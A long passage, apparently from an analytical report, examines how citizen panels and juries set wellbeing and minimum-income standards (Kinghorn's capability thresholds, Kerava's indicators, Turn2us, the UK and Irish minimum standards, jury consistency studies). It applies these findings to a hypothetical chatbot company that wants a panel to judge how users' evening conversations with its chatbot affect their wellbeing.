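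Later work has nevertheless built on it. Kinghorn and Afentou (2021), in *Eliciting a monetary threshold for a year of sufficient capability*, told 69 new participants what the sufficient level was and asked them how much a year at that level is worth. Representatives of the participants' groups settled on £33,500. The University of Bristol's *Use of ICECAP in decision making* tells researchers that the sufficient level has been estimated for the UK. Neither publication reconsidered where the level should be, whereas citizens have renewed Britain's Minimum Income Standard since 2008. The project plan, the University of Birmingham's *Investigating deliberative methods for setting a monetary capability threshold*, included a comparison of the public workshops with three workshops of policy-makers and an online survey. This would have been a useful check, but Kinghorn's paper on the sufficient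 level does not report it.

### Agreeing on the line but not on the person

A threshold is of little use if people can't agree on who is above it. The practice exercise in Kinghorn's workshops gives some idea of how hard it is to agree, because nearly all the participants rated the same fictional people. Kinghorn and Afentou converted the ratings into scores from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). The person with dementia got an average score of 0.43, but individual scores ranged from 0 to 0.93.

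The raters' age, sex and own wellbeing did not explain the differences. Recordings of the discussions suggest that people were answering different questions. Some judged from the facts in the description, such as a son who kept in regular contact and a neighbour who looked in, while others tried to answer as the person would. One participant said that the depressed 19-year-old would choose level 1, while an outsider might often choose 3 or 4. Participants also disagreed about what the words meant, such as whether renting a flat makes someone less independent and whether a married person can be completely independent.

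Raters of chatbot conversations have the same choice. Even if two raters accept the panel's criterion and threshold, one who takes the evening talker's own view may conclude that she has plenty of companionship, while one who looks at her life from outside may conclude that she has none. Before the company can test its model against the panel's verdict, someone has to decide whose view the raters should take. That is partly a value judgement, so it would be better to leave it to the panel than to whoever writes the rating instructions.

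The average score for the person with dementia combines answers to two different questions, and hiring more raters would not solve this. With 61 ratings and a standard deviation of 0.16, the average has a standard error of only about 0.02, so another 61 people recruited in the same way would probably produce a similar one. Kinghorn and Afentou suggest telling raters which perspective to take, although they aren't sure that people would stick to it.

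Dementia may be an especially hard case because it can affect how people see their own situation. Scores for a fictional person with a severe visual impairment ranged less widely, from 0.42 to 0.95. The descriptions were also short, and participants filled in missing details from their own lives. A rater with a long series of conversations would have more information, though people in distress may well describe their lives in ways that are just as open to disagreement.

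### Five indicators for a Finnish town

Hot or Cool, a think tank that campaigns for alternatives to GDP as a measure of success, worked with the town council of Kerava, near Helsinki, to recruit a panel of residents by lottery. The organisers started without a wellbeing scale. They planned for the residents to meet on three evenings, listen to experts, talk to policy-makers and decide on the five most important components of a good life. Statisticians would then help the residents choose an indicator for each.

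On 18 May 2026 the panel's 33 members presented their chosen indicators to local politicians: feelings of safety, loneliness, volunteering, youth wellbeing, and local biodiversity (measured by tree canopy). The council has promised to use them to monitor its wellbeing strategy and to collect new data where necessary. According to Hot or Cool, no previous minipublic had addressed what should replace or complement GDP.

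The five items differ in kind. Loneliness is a criterion that a survey question can track fairly directly. Tree canopy is an imperfect indicator, since a town can have plenty of trees and little other wildlife. Listing youth wellbeing mostly postpones the work of setting a criterion, because somebody still has to say what it means for a young person to be doing well. The published list also has no thresholds, so the council will be able to see whether loneliness is rising or falling, but the list doesn't specify how much is too much.

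Even so, loneliness would be a good choice for the case of the evening talks, because it is the outcome that matters and using it requires no assumption about the habits that go with it. A panel that had chosen "time spent with a chatbot" instead would have repeated the raters' mistake from three years earlier.

Members were mostly happy with the result, and one was pleased that people in such a large group thought alike. This suggests the meetings went well, but the members had just spent three evenings reaching a joint decision, and another 33 residents might have been equally pleased with five other indicators. Hot or Cool has promised a report on its methods. In its posts about the project, it doesn't say how many people turned down the invitation, how the panel voted or whether anyone used AI.

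Earlier in 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics had chosen its own headline measures without a citizen panel. Hot or Cool lists all seven: life satisfaction, self-reported health, trust in government, trust in other people, the share of young people who are not in work, education or training, GDP per capita, and greenhouse gas emissions. None of them is on Kerava's list. The statisticians were choosing for a country and the residents for a town, which has little control over GDP, so the lists may differ even if citizens and statisticians care about the same things. Testing whether the panel made the difference would require giving both groups the same task.

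### Thriving in financial hardship

Turn2us, the charity where Alexandrova and Fabian tried out their method, wanted an account of thriving to guide its grants, advice and campaigns. It needed to know what thriving means to people who are short of money, so it did not need a cross-section of the public. *A coproduced theory of ‘thriving’ for people experiencing financial hardship* (Fabian, Alexandrova and Cinamon-Nair, 2021) describes how the project worked.

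The researchers first surveyed 1,571 current and former users of the charity. Members of a twelve-person working group then interviewed each other about what thriving meant to them and what the charity needed. The group included four people who had lived through financial hardship, five charity staff and three academics. Two of the academics analysed the transcripts separately and brought draft models back to the group. Ten more people with experience of hardship then discussed the revised draft at a half-day workshop. If they had broadly rejected it, the working group would have had to start again.

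The result was a theory in the form of a tree. The roots and soil are what a person needs first, such as financial security, health, and freedom from discrimination. The trunk and branches are the process of finding out what kind of life suits them. The leaves and flowers are signs that the person is thriving, such as strong relationships, control over their life, and a sense of purpose. Participants rarely mentioned pleasure or satisfaction with life. An evening talker with secure housing and good health might have strong roots but lack the relationships that indicate thriving.

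The group found no satisfactory way to measure any of this. Long questionnaires would burden people who came to the charity in a crisis, and the charity had already found life satisfaction scales too insensitive to detect the effects of its help. Participants also raised the problem of adaptive preferences unprompted. One woman said she would have called herself satisfied while living with an abusive husband, and recognised this as a mistake only after long reflection and a divorce.

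Turn2us recruited participants by emailing its own list of people interested in such projects, rather than by lottery, and it can remove anyone from the list who has been rude or domineering. The working group's task was intellectually demanding, so all four of its members with experience of hardship had some higher education. The charity also mainly supports people with a profession or a trade. The workshop added younger people, recent migrants and others missing from the working group, but Fabian and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover every experience of hardship.

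The experts also had a larger role than experts have on a panel chosen by lottery. Staff and academics belonged to the group, gave interviews and could argue against others' proposals. This helps keep a theory practical, but it makes it harder to tell whose views the theory reflects.

A company could use the same method to hear from heavy chatbot users, most of whom a random panel would miss, but it shouldn't recruit them the same way. If the company kept its own list of cooperative users and could remove difficult ones, outsiders would have little reason to trust the group's conclusions.

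Turn2us checked its theory of thriving with its workshop participants and later, with limited success, with a wider group. After the workshop, participants gave the model an average of 80 out of 100 for how well it reflected what thriving meant to them. One gave it 30 but was satisfied with the more accessible public version. The charity later invited the roughly 5,000 readers of its newsletter to comment on the final report. Only 17 answered, and their average agreement was about 4 out of 5. People who read such a report and fill in a survey about it are probably more sympathetic than most.

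### What the organisers had already decided

In all three projects the organisers made choices that narrowed what participants could conclude. Kinghorn's participants could move the threshold for each attribute but couldn't change the attributes. One woman protested that love, friendship and support urgently needed separate questions. She also raised her threshold because of support alone, so her choice of level 3 is little evidence of how much love or friendship she thought was enough. The same problem would arise with the evening talks, because a chatbot may well offer support without being a friend.

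The examples that organisers choose can also influence a panel's verdict. Kinghorn's pilot group read about a person with multiple sclerosis who lived alone and had recently stopped working. The researchers decided that this set of examples was too bleak, so later groups read instead about an employed person with a visual impairment, a partner and a child. The pilot group set the higher threshold for independence. This may be a coincidence, since one small group can differ from the others for many reasons, but a company that gave its panel example conversations could unintentionally shift a threshold in the same way.

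The researchers in the Turn2us project influenced its result through both the survey and the analysis. One survey question asked people to rank five descriptions of thriving, each of which the researchers had matched to an academic theory of wellbeing. One of the two analysts had published a view of wellbeing that rejects defining it as happiness, and the researchers later conceded that this might help explain why happiness hardly features in the result. There were some safeguards against this influence. The other analyst had no background in wellbeing research and found similar themes, and the researchers made the interview data public. Participants also rejected early versions of the model as too technical.

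Before the Kerava panel met, Hot or Cool decided that members would choose five indicators, few enough for the public to remember. It did not explicitly raise sustainability, which it considers central, but the panel still chose tree canopy as an indicator. Hot or Cool also encouraged members to pick indicators that already existed or that the town could easily collect.

Organisers can't avoid all such choices. Three dozen people starting from scratch with only a few days need some structure, and a town has good reason to want indicators it can afford. But none of these projects tested how much the structure mattered by giving similar groups different options. A company could do this fairly cheaply by splitting its panel at random for the first day, giving each half a different starting list, and checking whether the two lists still differed after discussion.

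The preference for existing data was fairly harmless in Kerava, but it would be the most dangerous of these choices for a chatbot company. The company's existing data are mostly its users' conversations, which its model also scores. A panel that kept to indicators the company could easily collect would end up checking the model against the same evidence the model had used. It could not detect a friendship, or the loss of one, that never came up in a chat.

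## A standard that citizens have renewed since 2008

Kinghorn's workshops, the Kerava panel and the Turn2us group each reached a verdict once. A company that wants to keep its standard current also needs to know what happens when new people revisit an old verdict. Britain's Minimum Income Standard has the longest record of this. Since 2008, groups of ordinary people have listed what a household needs to live with dignity, and researchers have worked out what income would pay for it. More than 160 groups have taken part, each with new members, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026). Loughborough University carries out the research with support from the foundation, a charity that works on poverty.

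The result is a standard of living, which is narrower than wellbeing. The groups interpret dignity generously and include gifts, hobbies and a yearly holiday, but they can only list things that money buys. An evening talker could afford everything on the list, including a monthly meal out, and still be lonely because they have no friend to share it with.

The groups aren't quite minipublics either. Researchers recruit people from a range of backgrounds but don't report using a lottery. Each group also consists of the kind of people whose needs it decides on, such as parents or pensioners.

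### How the groups build a list

Every few years, groups draw up the whole list from scratch, which the researchers call a rebase. The latest, described in the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2024* (2024), took 38 groups and more than 130 hours of discussion:

1. Two orientation groups spent two hours each on questions that affect the rest of the list, such as what kind of home a household needs.
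2. Thirteen task groups spent six hours each listing what an invented person in their own situation would need. They agreed on the quality of each item, where to buy it and how long it should last.
3. Nineteen checkback groups went through these lists and confirmed or corrected them.
4. Four final groups checked the results once more.

Researchers then price each item and divide by the number of weeks it should last. A £260 sofa that lasts ten years adds 50p a week. Using an invented person discourages participants from listing their own tastes.

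Experts have a limited role. The groups describe ordinary meals, a nutritionist turns them into a healthy weekly menu, and later groups check that people would eat it. The groups decide that people should be able to keep their homes warm, and an energy expert calculates how much fuel that takes.

The line between value judgements and technical ones isn't always clear. In 2022 the researchers recalculated the food budget for households without children because the population had become heavier since 2008. This was reasonable, since heavier people need more food. But it also built into the standard a change that few people would call an improvement, and the researchers apparently didn't ask the groups whether it should count. A company's engineers could do the same by updating what counts as normal chatbot use every year, and the panel might never notice that there was a value judgement to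 make.

### Why most of the list stays the same

New groups review the existing list between rebases. The current cycle began with the 2024 rebase. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2025* (2025) only updated the prices. A review followed in 2026, and the next rebase is due in 2028.

The 2026 review brought together 13 groups of seven to nine newly recruited people in cities across England, Scotland and Wales. The groups could change an item only if they gave a clear reason and reached consensus. Otherwise the item stayed on the list at its new price.

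This rule favours keeping the list as it is. Suppose the public is evenly split over whether people need some gadget, and no group ever agrees about it. The gadget will then stay on the list if it is already there and stay off if it isn't. Two panels with identical opinions could therefore uphold different standards just because they inherited different lists.

The rule also protects the standard from the quirks of a single group. *A Minimum Income Standard for the UK, 2008–2018* (Davis, Hirsch and colleagues, 2018) reports that a Welsh group wanted money for a fancy dress outfit on St David's Day. Groups elsewhere didn't agree, so it stayed off the list. Groups in Wales also proposed clothes for the end-of-school prom, which were added because groups in Scotland and England supported them. A rebase offers less protection. When pensioners started from scratch in 2014, many older people were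 worried about identity theft, and they included a paper shredder, which has not been on the list in other years.

The rule still allows changes. In 2026, adults without children put a £5.99 monthly streaming subscription back into their budget. Some participants said they could manage with free programmes, but others thought people needed to keep up with what everyone was talking about. One woman in Norwich had felt left out because she didn't know *Stranger Things*.

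An unchanged item is weak evidence of agreement, which is a drawback for a reference panel. The 2026 groups made no changes to clothing, for example. They may have been content with the list, or nobody may have proposed a change the others would accept. If a panel reviewed the company's standard in this way and left "one close friend is enough" unchanged, the company should want to know which of these had happened.

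Even in a rebase, the groups work from a definition of the minimum that earlier groups agreed in 2006, and researchers sometimes pass on earlier arguments. In 2024 a researcher in Manchester told a group of pensioners that their predecessors had wanted a second bedroom for couples so that one partner could sleep elsewhere if the other coughed all night.

### What changed in ten years

Davis and colleagues compared the lists over the first decade. Much had stayed the same, including the sofa, the weekly shop at Tesco and the principle that people should be able to give presents, but other items had changed considerably.

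| Item | 2008 | 2018 | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main holiday | A week in the UK | A week in the UK | No change |
| Mobile phone | Pay-as-you-go, for occasional use | Basic smartphone | Smartphones had become common, cheap and useful |
| Home internet | Only for families with children at secondary school | Every household | Services and discounts had moved online |
| Family transport | Mainly buses | One second-hand car | Buses seemed less adequate |
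| Care for pre-school children | Childminder | Nursery | Parents valued early learning more |
| Family meals out | Once a month | Four times a year | Unclear, possibly the recession |

A verdict can change because circumstances have changed, while people still want the same things for the same reasons, or because values have changed, so that people would now judge even the old circumstances differently. One test is to imagine telling the earlier group the new facts. If they would have reached the new verdict, changed circumstances are enough to explain it.

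The family car passes this test fairly easily. The parents of 2008 thought buses were good enough, but they would probably have wanted a car too if they had known how inadequate later parents would find the buses. Nursery care is harder to classify. Parents had come to believe, partly because the government said so, that nurseries prepare children for school. That is a factual belief, but they had also come to think that the choice of childcare shouldn't depend on its cost, which sounds more like a value.

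Meals out are the most worrying case. Parents cut them in 2012, after the recession, but didn't present the cut as a way to save money. Davis and colleagues suggest that austerity may have changed people's norms, whether or not they knew it. If so, the parents had adapted their preferences to having less, and asking them for their reasons would not have revealed it.

A group's values can also change because its members are different people, even if nobody has changed their mind. The clothing budget for pensioners rose from about two-thirds of the budget for working-age adults in 2008 to about nine-tenths by 2018. Women's jeans were on both lists. Davis and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a new generation of pensioners who think more like younger people. A company that convened panels three years apart would see the same effect if the kind of people who use chatbots had changed in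 the meantime.

The groups have been slow to add new technology. Davis and colleagues found that groups usually wait until it is common, affordable and practical, and then choose a basic version. The groups kept the television at 32 inches after 2014, although many people were buying bigger ones. But they can also include something because nearly everyone has it. A woman in Peterborough said of smartphones in 2018, "You can't explain why we need it", and added that everybody was expected to have one.

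This makes sense for phones, because a person without one misses messages and job offers. It would be a poor test for the evening talks, because a panel using it would approve them once most people had them, even if the talks had replaced people's friends.

### The move to private renting

Until 2026, groups had always agreed that pensioners and families with children could manage in social housing, which councils and housing associations let at lower rents. In 2014 the standard had changed to private renting for working-age adults without children, because groups thought they had little chance of getting anything else. In 2026 the groups made the same change for pensioners and families with children. They still thought social housing was adequate, but no longer thought a household could get it within a reasonable time. A father in Cardiff with a disabled son had been told to expect at least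 eight years on the waiting list.

The change had a large effect on the income people need before tax:

| Household | In social housing | In private rented housing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pensioner | £15,900 | £21,300 | £5,400 |
| Pensioner couple | £30,600 | £33,400 | £2,800 |
| Lone parent, two children | £59,800 | £67,600 | £7,800 |
| Couple, two children | £73,600 | £77,400 | £3,800 |

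A lone parent with two children needed £60,800 in 2025 and £67,600 in 2026. The groups' switch from social housing to private renting accounts for more than the whole £6,800 rise. If they had kept social housing, the figure would have fallen by £1,000, mainly because the government was paying for more childcare. The researchers published the result under both the old and the new housing assumption. Readers who saw only the totals might have concluded that the public had become more demanding. A company could also publish both results whenever a panel changes its standard.

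The standard now requires a higher income, but the home it describes isn't better in every respect. Participants regarded private tenancies as less secure, and they worried about damp, slow repairs and landlords who might sell up.

The groups still wanted a safe, warm and affordable home, but more seems to have changed than the means of getting one. One route had closed, yet waiting lists were already long in 2024, and that year's groups kept social housing even though they knew this. One parent in Sheffield thought she had been on a list for about 15 years, then learned that the council had cancelled her application long before. Pensioners in Manchester also kept the second bedroom for couples, although they had heard that councils would probably offer only one. One of them said the message to the government was "This is what we would like, but this is what we can't get."

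So the 2024 groups seem to have described the home people should be able to get, while the 2026 groups described the home they could get. Because the two years' groups would then have been answering different questions, their answers could differ even if neither values nor circumstances had changed much. Waiting times may also have grown, but the Joseph Rowntree Foundation doesn't compare them across the two years.

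The 2026 groups didn't apply the same test to everything. They described queues to register with a National Health Service dentist, long journeys to reach one and practices that dropped patients. Yet they kept NHS dentistry in the budget instead of replacing it with private treatment. Perhaps they thought an NHS dentist was hard to find but not impossible, or perhaps no group agreed on a replacement. A reference panel could avoid this uncertainty by stating at the start whether its standard describes what people should have or what they can realistically get.

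An earlier change to the housing standard looks more like a real lowering of expectations. Groups had wanted a separate bedroom for each child, up to a certain size of home. In 2016 they accepted more sharing, which Davis and colleagues link to the housing shortage and to rules that cut benefits for tenants with spare rooms. But parents didn't accept everything the rules implied. They still wanted separate rooms for a young brother and sister, and lone parents in Loughborough agreed that a mother could sleep in the living room, but only for a while.

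### Paying for treatment

In 2024, groups added £200 a year for each working-age adult to spend on private treatment, such as a few sessions of counselling or physiotherapy while waiting for the health service. Loughborough University's *A Minimum Income Standard for the UK in 2024* (2024) calls this a critical shift in what the public expects of the healthcare system.

"Expect" has two meanings here. People still thought everyone should have treatment within a reasonable time, but they no longer thought it would happen. On this reading, the £200 resembles the move to private renting, because in both cases people's values stayed the same while they lost confidence in a public service.

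The 2026 groups kept the £200 and extended it to pensioners, for more mixed reasons. Some pensioners said waits had got worse. Others argued that a bad back needs treatment at any age. A man in Edinburgh said people used to accept getting old and give things up, whereas he walked five miles every morning despite his arthritis. He was describing a change in what people think old age should be like, which shorter waiting lists would not reverse. The same £200 therefore reflects changed circumstances for some participants and changed values for others, which readers can't tell from the amount alone.

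### The same method in Ireland

Researchers in Ireland have used a similar method since 2004 for the country's Minimum Essential Standard of Living. Thornton, O'Carroll and Smith (2026), in *Minimum Essential Standard of Living*, thank 220 members of the public, who met in 29 groups for a total of 110 hours. Citizens review the list every six years, in several stages, so that no group can add or remove anything alone.

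Thornton and colleagues conclude that the needs are the same as before but people meet some of them differently. For example, older adults added a burglar alarm in 2019 to feel safe at home. The new groups still wanted to feel safe but thought an alarm was useless if nobody responded to it, so they replaced it with a video doorbell. Older adults also replaced the laptop with a tablet, partly to make video calls to grandchildren abroad. Working-age adults decided that a video doorbell was nice to have but not a need, although one participant expected this to change within five years.

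Other changes fit the conclusion less well. Households without children replaced a week's holiday in Ireland with one abroad, and Thornton and colleagues say affordability was the deciding factor. But for three of the four types of household, the new holiday costs more than the old one, even after adjusting for inflation. The price of Irish holidays may have risen faster than general inflation, but participants also gave sunshine as a reason, and destinations abroad were no sunnier in 2026 than in 2019.

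Older adults also cut the number of paid activities because they considered the earlier number unrealistic for someone living on a state pension. This and other changes, including dropping the daily newspaper, took about €31 a week off the social budget of an older person living alone. Yet the standard is supposed to describe what people should be able to have, whatever their income. The participants may have preferred walking groups to swimming, but low pensions may also have lowered their idea of what is enough.

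Thornton and colleagues point out that their standard rose by 23.6% between 2020 and 2026 while average prices rose by 24.9%, so the review didn't make the minimum more generous overall. This comparison is a useful check against demands that keep growing. It can't show that values stayed the same, because cuts in one area can offset additions in another, and it wouldn't flag a problem if people slowly settled for less.

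A deeper problem with the claim that needs never change is that researchers can define a need so broadly that almost any change becomes a new way of meeting it. For 20 years, the budget for an older person living alone has included a cat for company. In the latest review, some participants argued for a dog, which would get its owner out of the house and offer more emotional support. After seeing what a dog costs, the group kept the cat and suggested that anyone who preferred a dog could give up the holiday. If a future group replaced the cat with a chatbot, the researchers could still report that the need for company was unchanged.

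### AI and the lists

The published account of the 2026 British review doesn't mention AI services. The groups discussed smartphones, laptops, tablets, smart televisions and streaming, and nothing in the account suggests that the 2024 list included an AI subscription. Thornton and colleagues don't mention AI services among the changes in Ireland either. Participants may have brought up chatbots without the researchers reporting it. But chatbots had no visible effect on either standard, even though both sets of groups were still meeting in early 2026.

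AI's absence from the budget probably reflects the method more than how much AI matters to people. Many chatbots are free and run on the phone and laptop that the budget already covers, so they add nothing to it. A list of purchases will miss a large change in how people spend their evenings if the change costs nothing. A reference panel for wellbeing would have to ask about habits directly.

AI could still affect the budget indirectly, as the internet did when groups assumed that people would go online to find cheaper energy. Suppose a group in 2030 removes counselling from the £200. The budget would fall by the same amount whatever the reason. If waits for NHS counselling have disappeared, circumstances have changed. If participants believe that a chatbot works as well as a counsellor, that is a factual claim researchers can test. But if they think that people in distress don't need another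 person to talk to, their values have changed, possibly because of chatbots.

### Recording the reasons

A reference panel should therefore record its reasons along with its verdict. The British researchers record and transcribe every discussion but publish only extracts, which let readers tell the father on the waiting list from the man who walks five miles a day. Deeming (2020), in *Minimum income standards and reference budgets*, writes that researchers in this field don't generally make the full discussions available for reanalysis, and argues that they should. Deeming also rates the reliability of public-led standards as low, because they aren't designed to give consistent results outside the setting that produced them. Recorded reasons can help explain why two panels differ, though statistical tests are needed to show how often they would agree.

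For each criterion, indicator and threshold, the record should include the need behind it, the facts the panel relied on, and any disagreement. It should also show whether members endorsed an old item or merely failed to agree on changing it. The need has to be specific enough for a later panel to reject. For example, "someone who would notice if you were ill" is more precise than "company", which is too vague because a chatbot arguably provides it.

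A recorded reason also implies a prediction. If the British groups switched to private renting only because of the waiting lists for social housing, later groups should switch back once the lists are short. If they don't, the earlier groups had other reasons too. Similarly, a panel might decide that nightly chatbot use is no longer a sign of loneliness because most people who do it also see friends every week. The company can check that fact every year without convening a new panel. If it stops being true, the company must review the indicator to be consistent with the panel's reasoning.

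## Do different panels reach the same verdict?

Suppose the company's first panel decides that one close friend is enough, and a panel three years later says two. Before interpreting the change, the company needs to know whether the first panel would have given the same answer again, whether another panel meeting in the same month would have agreed, and whether the first panel's members still believed their answer after they went home. A panel could give the same answer every time and still disagree with another panel.

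*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) draws on the political scientist James Fishkin's view that a panel's decision should approximate what the whole population would decide if everyone deliberated. If so, two panels that clearly disagree can't both be good approximations. Agreement doesn't show that they are, though, because both panels could have made the same mistake.

### The same jury, twice

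Reconvening a panel is a poor test of whether it would reach the same verdict again, because members remember their verdict and may want to look consistent. To avoid this problem, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, used online juries whose members knew each other only by pseudonym. They gave the same jurors a similar case but changed the names they saw, so that the jurors wouldn't realise they had deliberated together before. Juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that whoever spoke first could send the same jury in different directions.

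The experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Juries matched their earlier decision about 63% of the time. Verdicts pooled from the votes of people who had not talked to each other matched only about 46% of the time. If a case has two equally likely verdicts, coin tosses will match half the time, so 63% is a modest result. Some mismatches may also have been sensible, since the cases were similar but not identical.

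Part of the consistency came from group polarisation, as discussion strengthened the view that most jurors held at the start. Consistency of this kind is weak evidence that a verdict would make a good standard. A panel of 35 people that always adopts whatever most of its members thought on arrival will repeat its verdict for as long as their opinions stay the same. But if 55% of the public think an evening with a chatbot counts as company, about 28% of such panels will start with a majority who think it doesn't. Two panels would then agree only about 60% of the time, even though each would repeat its own verdict. If 70% of the public held the view, two panels would agree about 99% of the time. So this kind of consistency is least informative on closely divided questions, which are the ones a company would most want a panel to settle.

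The panel in this example might also end with a unanimous vote after starting at 18 to 17. *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (2017) examines whether people who share an opinion reached it independently or by following each other, and concludes from court data that both herding and stubbornness play an important part. It also cites a model in which juries are less accurate when jurors' decisions are correlated. A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence if the 35 panel members followed one another than if they reached their views separately.

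Hardening can be justified, because the majority may have had the better arguments. But the final vote would look the same if members had only heard the majority view more often. The herding study looked for traces of influence across many juries, which a company with one or two panels can't do. Such a company can instead ask members for a private answer before the discussion and another afterwards, and publish both sets.

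### Two panels, one question

Direct comparisons between panels are scarce. Digital Health's *Citizens' juries back opt-out for health data* describes one in which organisers in England put the same questions about health records to two juries of 18. The first jury unanimously backed creating the records, and the second backed it with four members dissenting. The juries agreed well, and even the difference between them may be due to chance. If four of the 36 people would have dissented in either jury, a random split would have put all four in the same jury about 10% of the time.

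Agreement is easier when the question is broad. Three later juries considered pandemic data-sharing schemes, and the University of Manchester's *More transparency key to public support for health data sharing* reports that between 87% and 100% of jurors were at least broadly supportive. But 77% were "very much in support" of one scheme and only 38% of another. Two panels that both endorse "having people to talk to" could differ just as widely on how many people are enough. Kinghorn's workshops used the same scale but apparently settled on at least four different thresholds.

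The best evidence on why panels diverge comes from Scotland. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) compared three juries that met in late 2013 and early 2014 to agree on principles for wind farm development. Coldstream had no wind farm nearby, Helensburgh had a proposal for one, and Aberfeldy already had a large one running. The juries had the same task, facilitators and timetable, but two of the five witnesses were different in Coldstream. Jurors heard and questioned witnesses on one Saturday, then returned two or three weeks later for a day of deliberation. They filled in questionnaires at the start and end of each day.

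The table gives each jury's average support for wind power, on a scale from −12 to 12.

| Jury | Start | After the evidence | After the break | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (15 people) | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh (14 people) | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy (18 people) | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

All three juries became less favourable, but the gap between the most and least favourable jury grew from under 4 points at the start to over 10 at the end. Their principles differed too. Helensburgh was the only jury that didn't ask for the public to be involved in decisions.

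Most of the change came on the first day, when jurors heard the evidence. Across all 47 jurors, support fell by 3.1 points that day, hardly moved during the break, and fell by another 0.8 on the day of deliberation. The two days were equally long, so extra time doesn't explain the larger drop on the first. Thompson and colleagues suspect that jurors listened closely because they knew they would have to defend their views later. Jurors also talked to each other on the first day, over lunch and while preparing questions, so discussion may explain some of that day's drop.

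Thompson and colleagues conclude that similar factors shaped opinion in the different places, mainly new information and the prospect of having to justify a view. This fits Coldstream and Helensburgh better than Aberfeldy, where the evidence made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because people there already knew what living near a wind farm was like. The results also differed, with the same kind of evidence lowering support by 7 points in Helensburgh and by about 1 in Aberfeldy.

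Helensburgh had several peculiarities that could explain this. One is the proposed wind farm, although many jurors hadn't heard of it. A nearby nuclear submarine base employed many local people, and several jurors kept arguing for nuclear power, as one of the witnesses did. The jury had ten men and four women. The recruiters found that most of the people who failed to turn up had been moderate supporters of wind energy. Only one juror favoured wind farms throughout, and reported feeling like "the only one". Each town had a single jury, and it would take at least two per town to separate the effect of the place from the effect of who came.

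The recruiters discovered the problem because they had asked about wind energy in advance, as one question among others, without revealing the panel's topic. A company could likewise ask invited people about their chatbot use, then check whether those who stayed at home differed from those who came. The Scottish results also suggest that a panel's briefing deserves as much scrutiny as its discussion. If two panels hear different witnesses and reach different verdicts, the company won't know whether the difference comes from the members or from what they heard.

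### Averages that hide changes of mind

The Scottish averages all moved the same way, but in health research people often change their answers in opposite directions, which leaves the average unchanged. Health economists ask members of the public to rate states of ill health on a scale where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as being dead, and negative numbers are worse than being dead. In one common method, the time trade-off, they ask people how many years of a life in poor health they would give up to live the remaining years in full health.

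In *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values* (Karimi, Brazier and Paisley, 2019), 57 people valued six health states in this way before and after a group discussion. On average, about three-quarters of them changed their value for a given state, mostly by 0.1 or more. But the average value for each state moved by at most 0.06, and none of these shifts was statistically significant. For the state whose average moved most, from 0.07 to 0.01, 22 people raised their value and 25 lowered it.

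Recordings of the meetings suggest that people compared experiences more than they persuaded each other. Of 33 disagreements, 19 ended with both sides keeping their opinion, nine were passed over, and only five ended in agreement. Participants also said 47 times that they were unsure of their answers. One thought that everyone would probably give different numbers if they repeated the exercise the next day.

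Many of the changes may therefore have had nothing to do with the discussion. Karimi and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without meeting, but Peacock and colleagues had one in an earlier study of about 365 people. Some values changed between the two interviews, but people who did a reflection exercise at home in between gave much the same average values as people who did not.

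A new panel may also disagree with the first, even if the first panel's averages stayed steady. In the Karimi study, individual answers for the more severe states had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the difference between the averages of two random panels of 34 would have a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/34), or about 0.12. About one time in ten, the two averages would differ by more than 0.2, which is over three times the largest shift after discussion. This assumes that members answer independently. If they influence each other, two panels could end up further apart.

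How organisers ask the second time can make opinions look steadier than they are. Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, brought 15 people together five times over six months to value 41 descriptions of ill health. After each discussion, members could revise the answers they had just given. They changed 16 of 441 answers, or 3.6%, and the average effect on the group's mean was about 0.005. Participants in the Karimi study had to answer again without seeing their earlier numbers, which probably explains a good part of the difference, because leaving an old answer alone takes no effort. A company should therefore have a new panel write down its own answers before showing it the old standard.

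Other studies found larger shifts. In *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals’ Health State Valuations?*, Robinson and Bryan (2013) used the person trade-off, which asks how many people with one condition a health service would have to treat to do as much good as treating a given number with another. After discussion, 74% of the 50 participants changed at least one answer. The averages fell for eight of the nine states, and the typical change was 0.18. But the person trade-off gives less repeatable answers than the time trade-off, and it brings in questions of fairness between patients.

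McIntosh and colleagues found smaller falls among 193 people in Canada, mostly for severe states. The statistically significant changes averaged 0.034. In West Africa, Akunne and colleagues asked groups to agree on a single value for each state, and the groups judged ill health about 20% more severe than their members had on average beforehand. That study is the most relevant to a reference panel because the panel also has to reach a joint verdict. It suggests that a panel's standard could be stricter or more lenient than the average of its members' private views. The company should therefore use the same procedure each time, or the effect of switching from voting to consensus could be mistaken for a change in what people value.

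Robinson and Bryan point out that a changed answer is a sign of unreliable measurement if people come with settled preferences, but an intended result of deliberation if they work out what they think by talking. Their interviews lend some support to the second view. Members' private answers on arrival are therefore a useful comparison for a reference panel, but they aren't necessarily what the members really think.

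### After the members go home

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue, without asking them to agree on a verdict. This makes it suitable for tracking opinions over time. America in One Room, a deliberative poll in the United States, brought more than 500 randomly selected voters together for a weekend. Fishkin, Bradburn and colleagues (2024) surveyed them and a control group again about a year later, and found that the two groups differed significantly in both their voting intentions and their actual votes.

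Changes in opinion on the issues seem to have lasted less well. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site, describes the participants as more moderate in the short run and more active in civic life in the long run, and asks students why people went back to their old views. In a later poll on democratic reform, the share of Republicans who supported online voter registration rose from 30% to 48% over the weekend, then fell to 38% after three months, leaving a little under half of the gain.

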